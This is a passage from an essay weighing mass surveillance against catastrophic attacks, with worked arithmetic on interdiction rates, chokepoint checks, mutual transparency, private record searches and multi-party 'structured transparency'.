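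We can't tell from a character in a novel how often surveillance radicalizes people, but we can calculate how much radicalization would cancel its benefit. Raising interdiction from 68% to 84% halves the share of attackers who get through, so the gain disappears if surveillance doubles the number who try. Raising it from 68% to 99.98% cuts that share by a factor of 1,600, so attempts would have to increase 1,600-fold to cancel the gain. The objection is therefore strongest against the partial, clumsy surveillance that governments are most likely to build.

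Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might be necessary. He wants governments to work on deradicalization, which would lower N somewhat. He also wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that people can find the dangerous ones in advance and leave them undeveloped. If that worked for a given weapon, N would be zero and nobody would need to watch for it. However, attackers could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase a risk by producing dangerous information.

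### Watching a few chokepoints

The least intrusive alternative is to watch only what an attacker must have. Bostrom suggests starting with such partial measures in biotechnology. Authorities could track key materials and equipment, suppliers could check who their customers are, and laboratories could make it easier for staff to report concerns.

Checks at chokepoints, like tests limited to people with access to a certain kind of laboratory, flag far fewer innocent people than a search of everyone. They can also be very reliable. If an attacker has to pass four independent checks, each with a 90% chance of catching them, only one in 10,000 gets through. That is reliable enough for 100 attempts a year, even if resistance stops no attacks.

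But all of this depends on attackers having no way around the chokepoint. If 1% of attackers already own the equipment or find a supplier who doesn't check, interdiction can stop at most 99% of them. With 100 attempts a year and resistance that stops half, the yearly risk of a successful attack is then at least 39%. Attackers will also look for careless suppliers, so the share who evade the chokepoint could be much higher than 1%. Bostrom therefore thinks chokepoints protect against only some weapons, and perhaps only for a while. They can't help if a weapon's ingredients are as common as glass and batteries.

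Still, chokepoints seem the best place to start, because they reduce both attempts and the number of innocent people under suspicion. Protection installed in advance would make chokepoints more useful, since the 39% falls to about 1% if that protection stops 99% of the attacks that begin.

### Mutual transparency and private searches

Other proposals accept extensive surveillance and try to make it safer. David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* (1998) is associated with mutual transparency, in which citizens can watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. Nielsen cites it alongside a reply in which Schneier calls the transparent society a myth.

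In the arithmetic, mutual transparency mainly lowers the chance that a tyrant takes over unnoticed. It also gives each plotter more potential watchers, but they are untrained and may not recognize what they see. Attackers could also study the watchers and learn what they miss, which is a serious drawback for interdiction. With 100 attempts a year, a blind spot is too large even if only one attacker finds it. Citizens who can watch the police might also see an abuse but be unable to stop it, because only the police can make arrests.

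Nielsen asks whether surveillance could protect against catastrophe while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though by "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, not literal proof. He is encouraged that most existing systems are badly designed for this purpose, because that leaves obvious things to improve. They have little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among people with different motives, and face no real competition. He proposes a direction for research, not a finished design.

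Some tools for searching records without exposing innocent people already exist. Suppose the police want to know which phones were near all three of a series of crimes. With suitable encryption, they can compare the phone companies' lists of phones near each crime and learn only the numbers that appear on all three. If each list contains a random 1% of a city's million phones, about one innocent person's number will appear on all of them, and the police never see the other 30,000 or so entries. This protection doesn't make the police any less likely to find the culprit, but they have to know what to look for, so the search is less useful against an attacker who has not yet left a recognizable trace.

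Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which the system works only if several independent parties agree and each sees only what it needs. Suppose that there are five such parties, and that each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 1% chance of being unavailable when a genuine warning comes in:

| Who must agree to a search | Chance that corrupt parties can abuse the system | Chance that a genuine search cannot go ahead |
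|---|---|---|
| One party acting alone | 10% | 1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.001% |

Requiring all five parties protects very well against tyranny, but it blocks one genuine search in 20, which is too many for a watch that has to stop 99.98% of attackers. Requiring any three is reliable enough and cuts the danger of abuse to less than a tenth of what a single party would pose. But the parties must be independent, because if one government appoints all five, a corrupt government may corrupt them all together.
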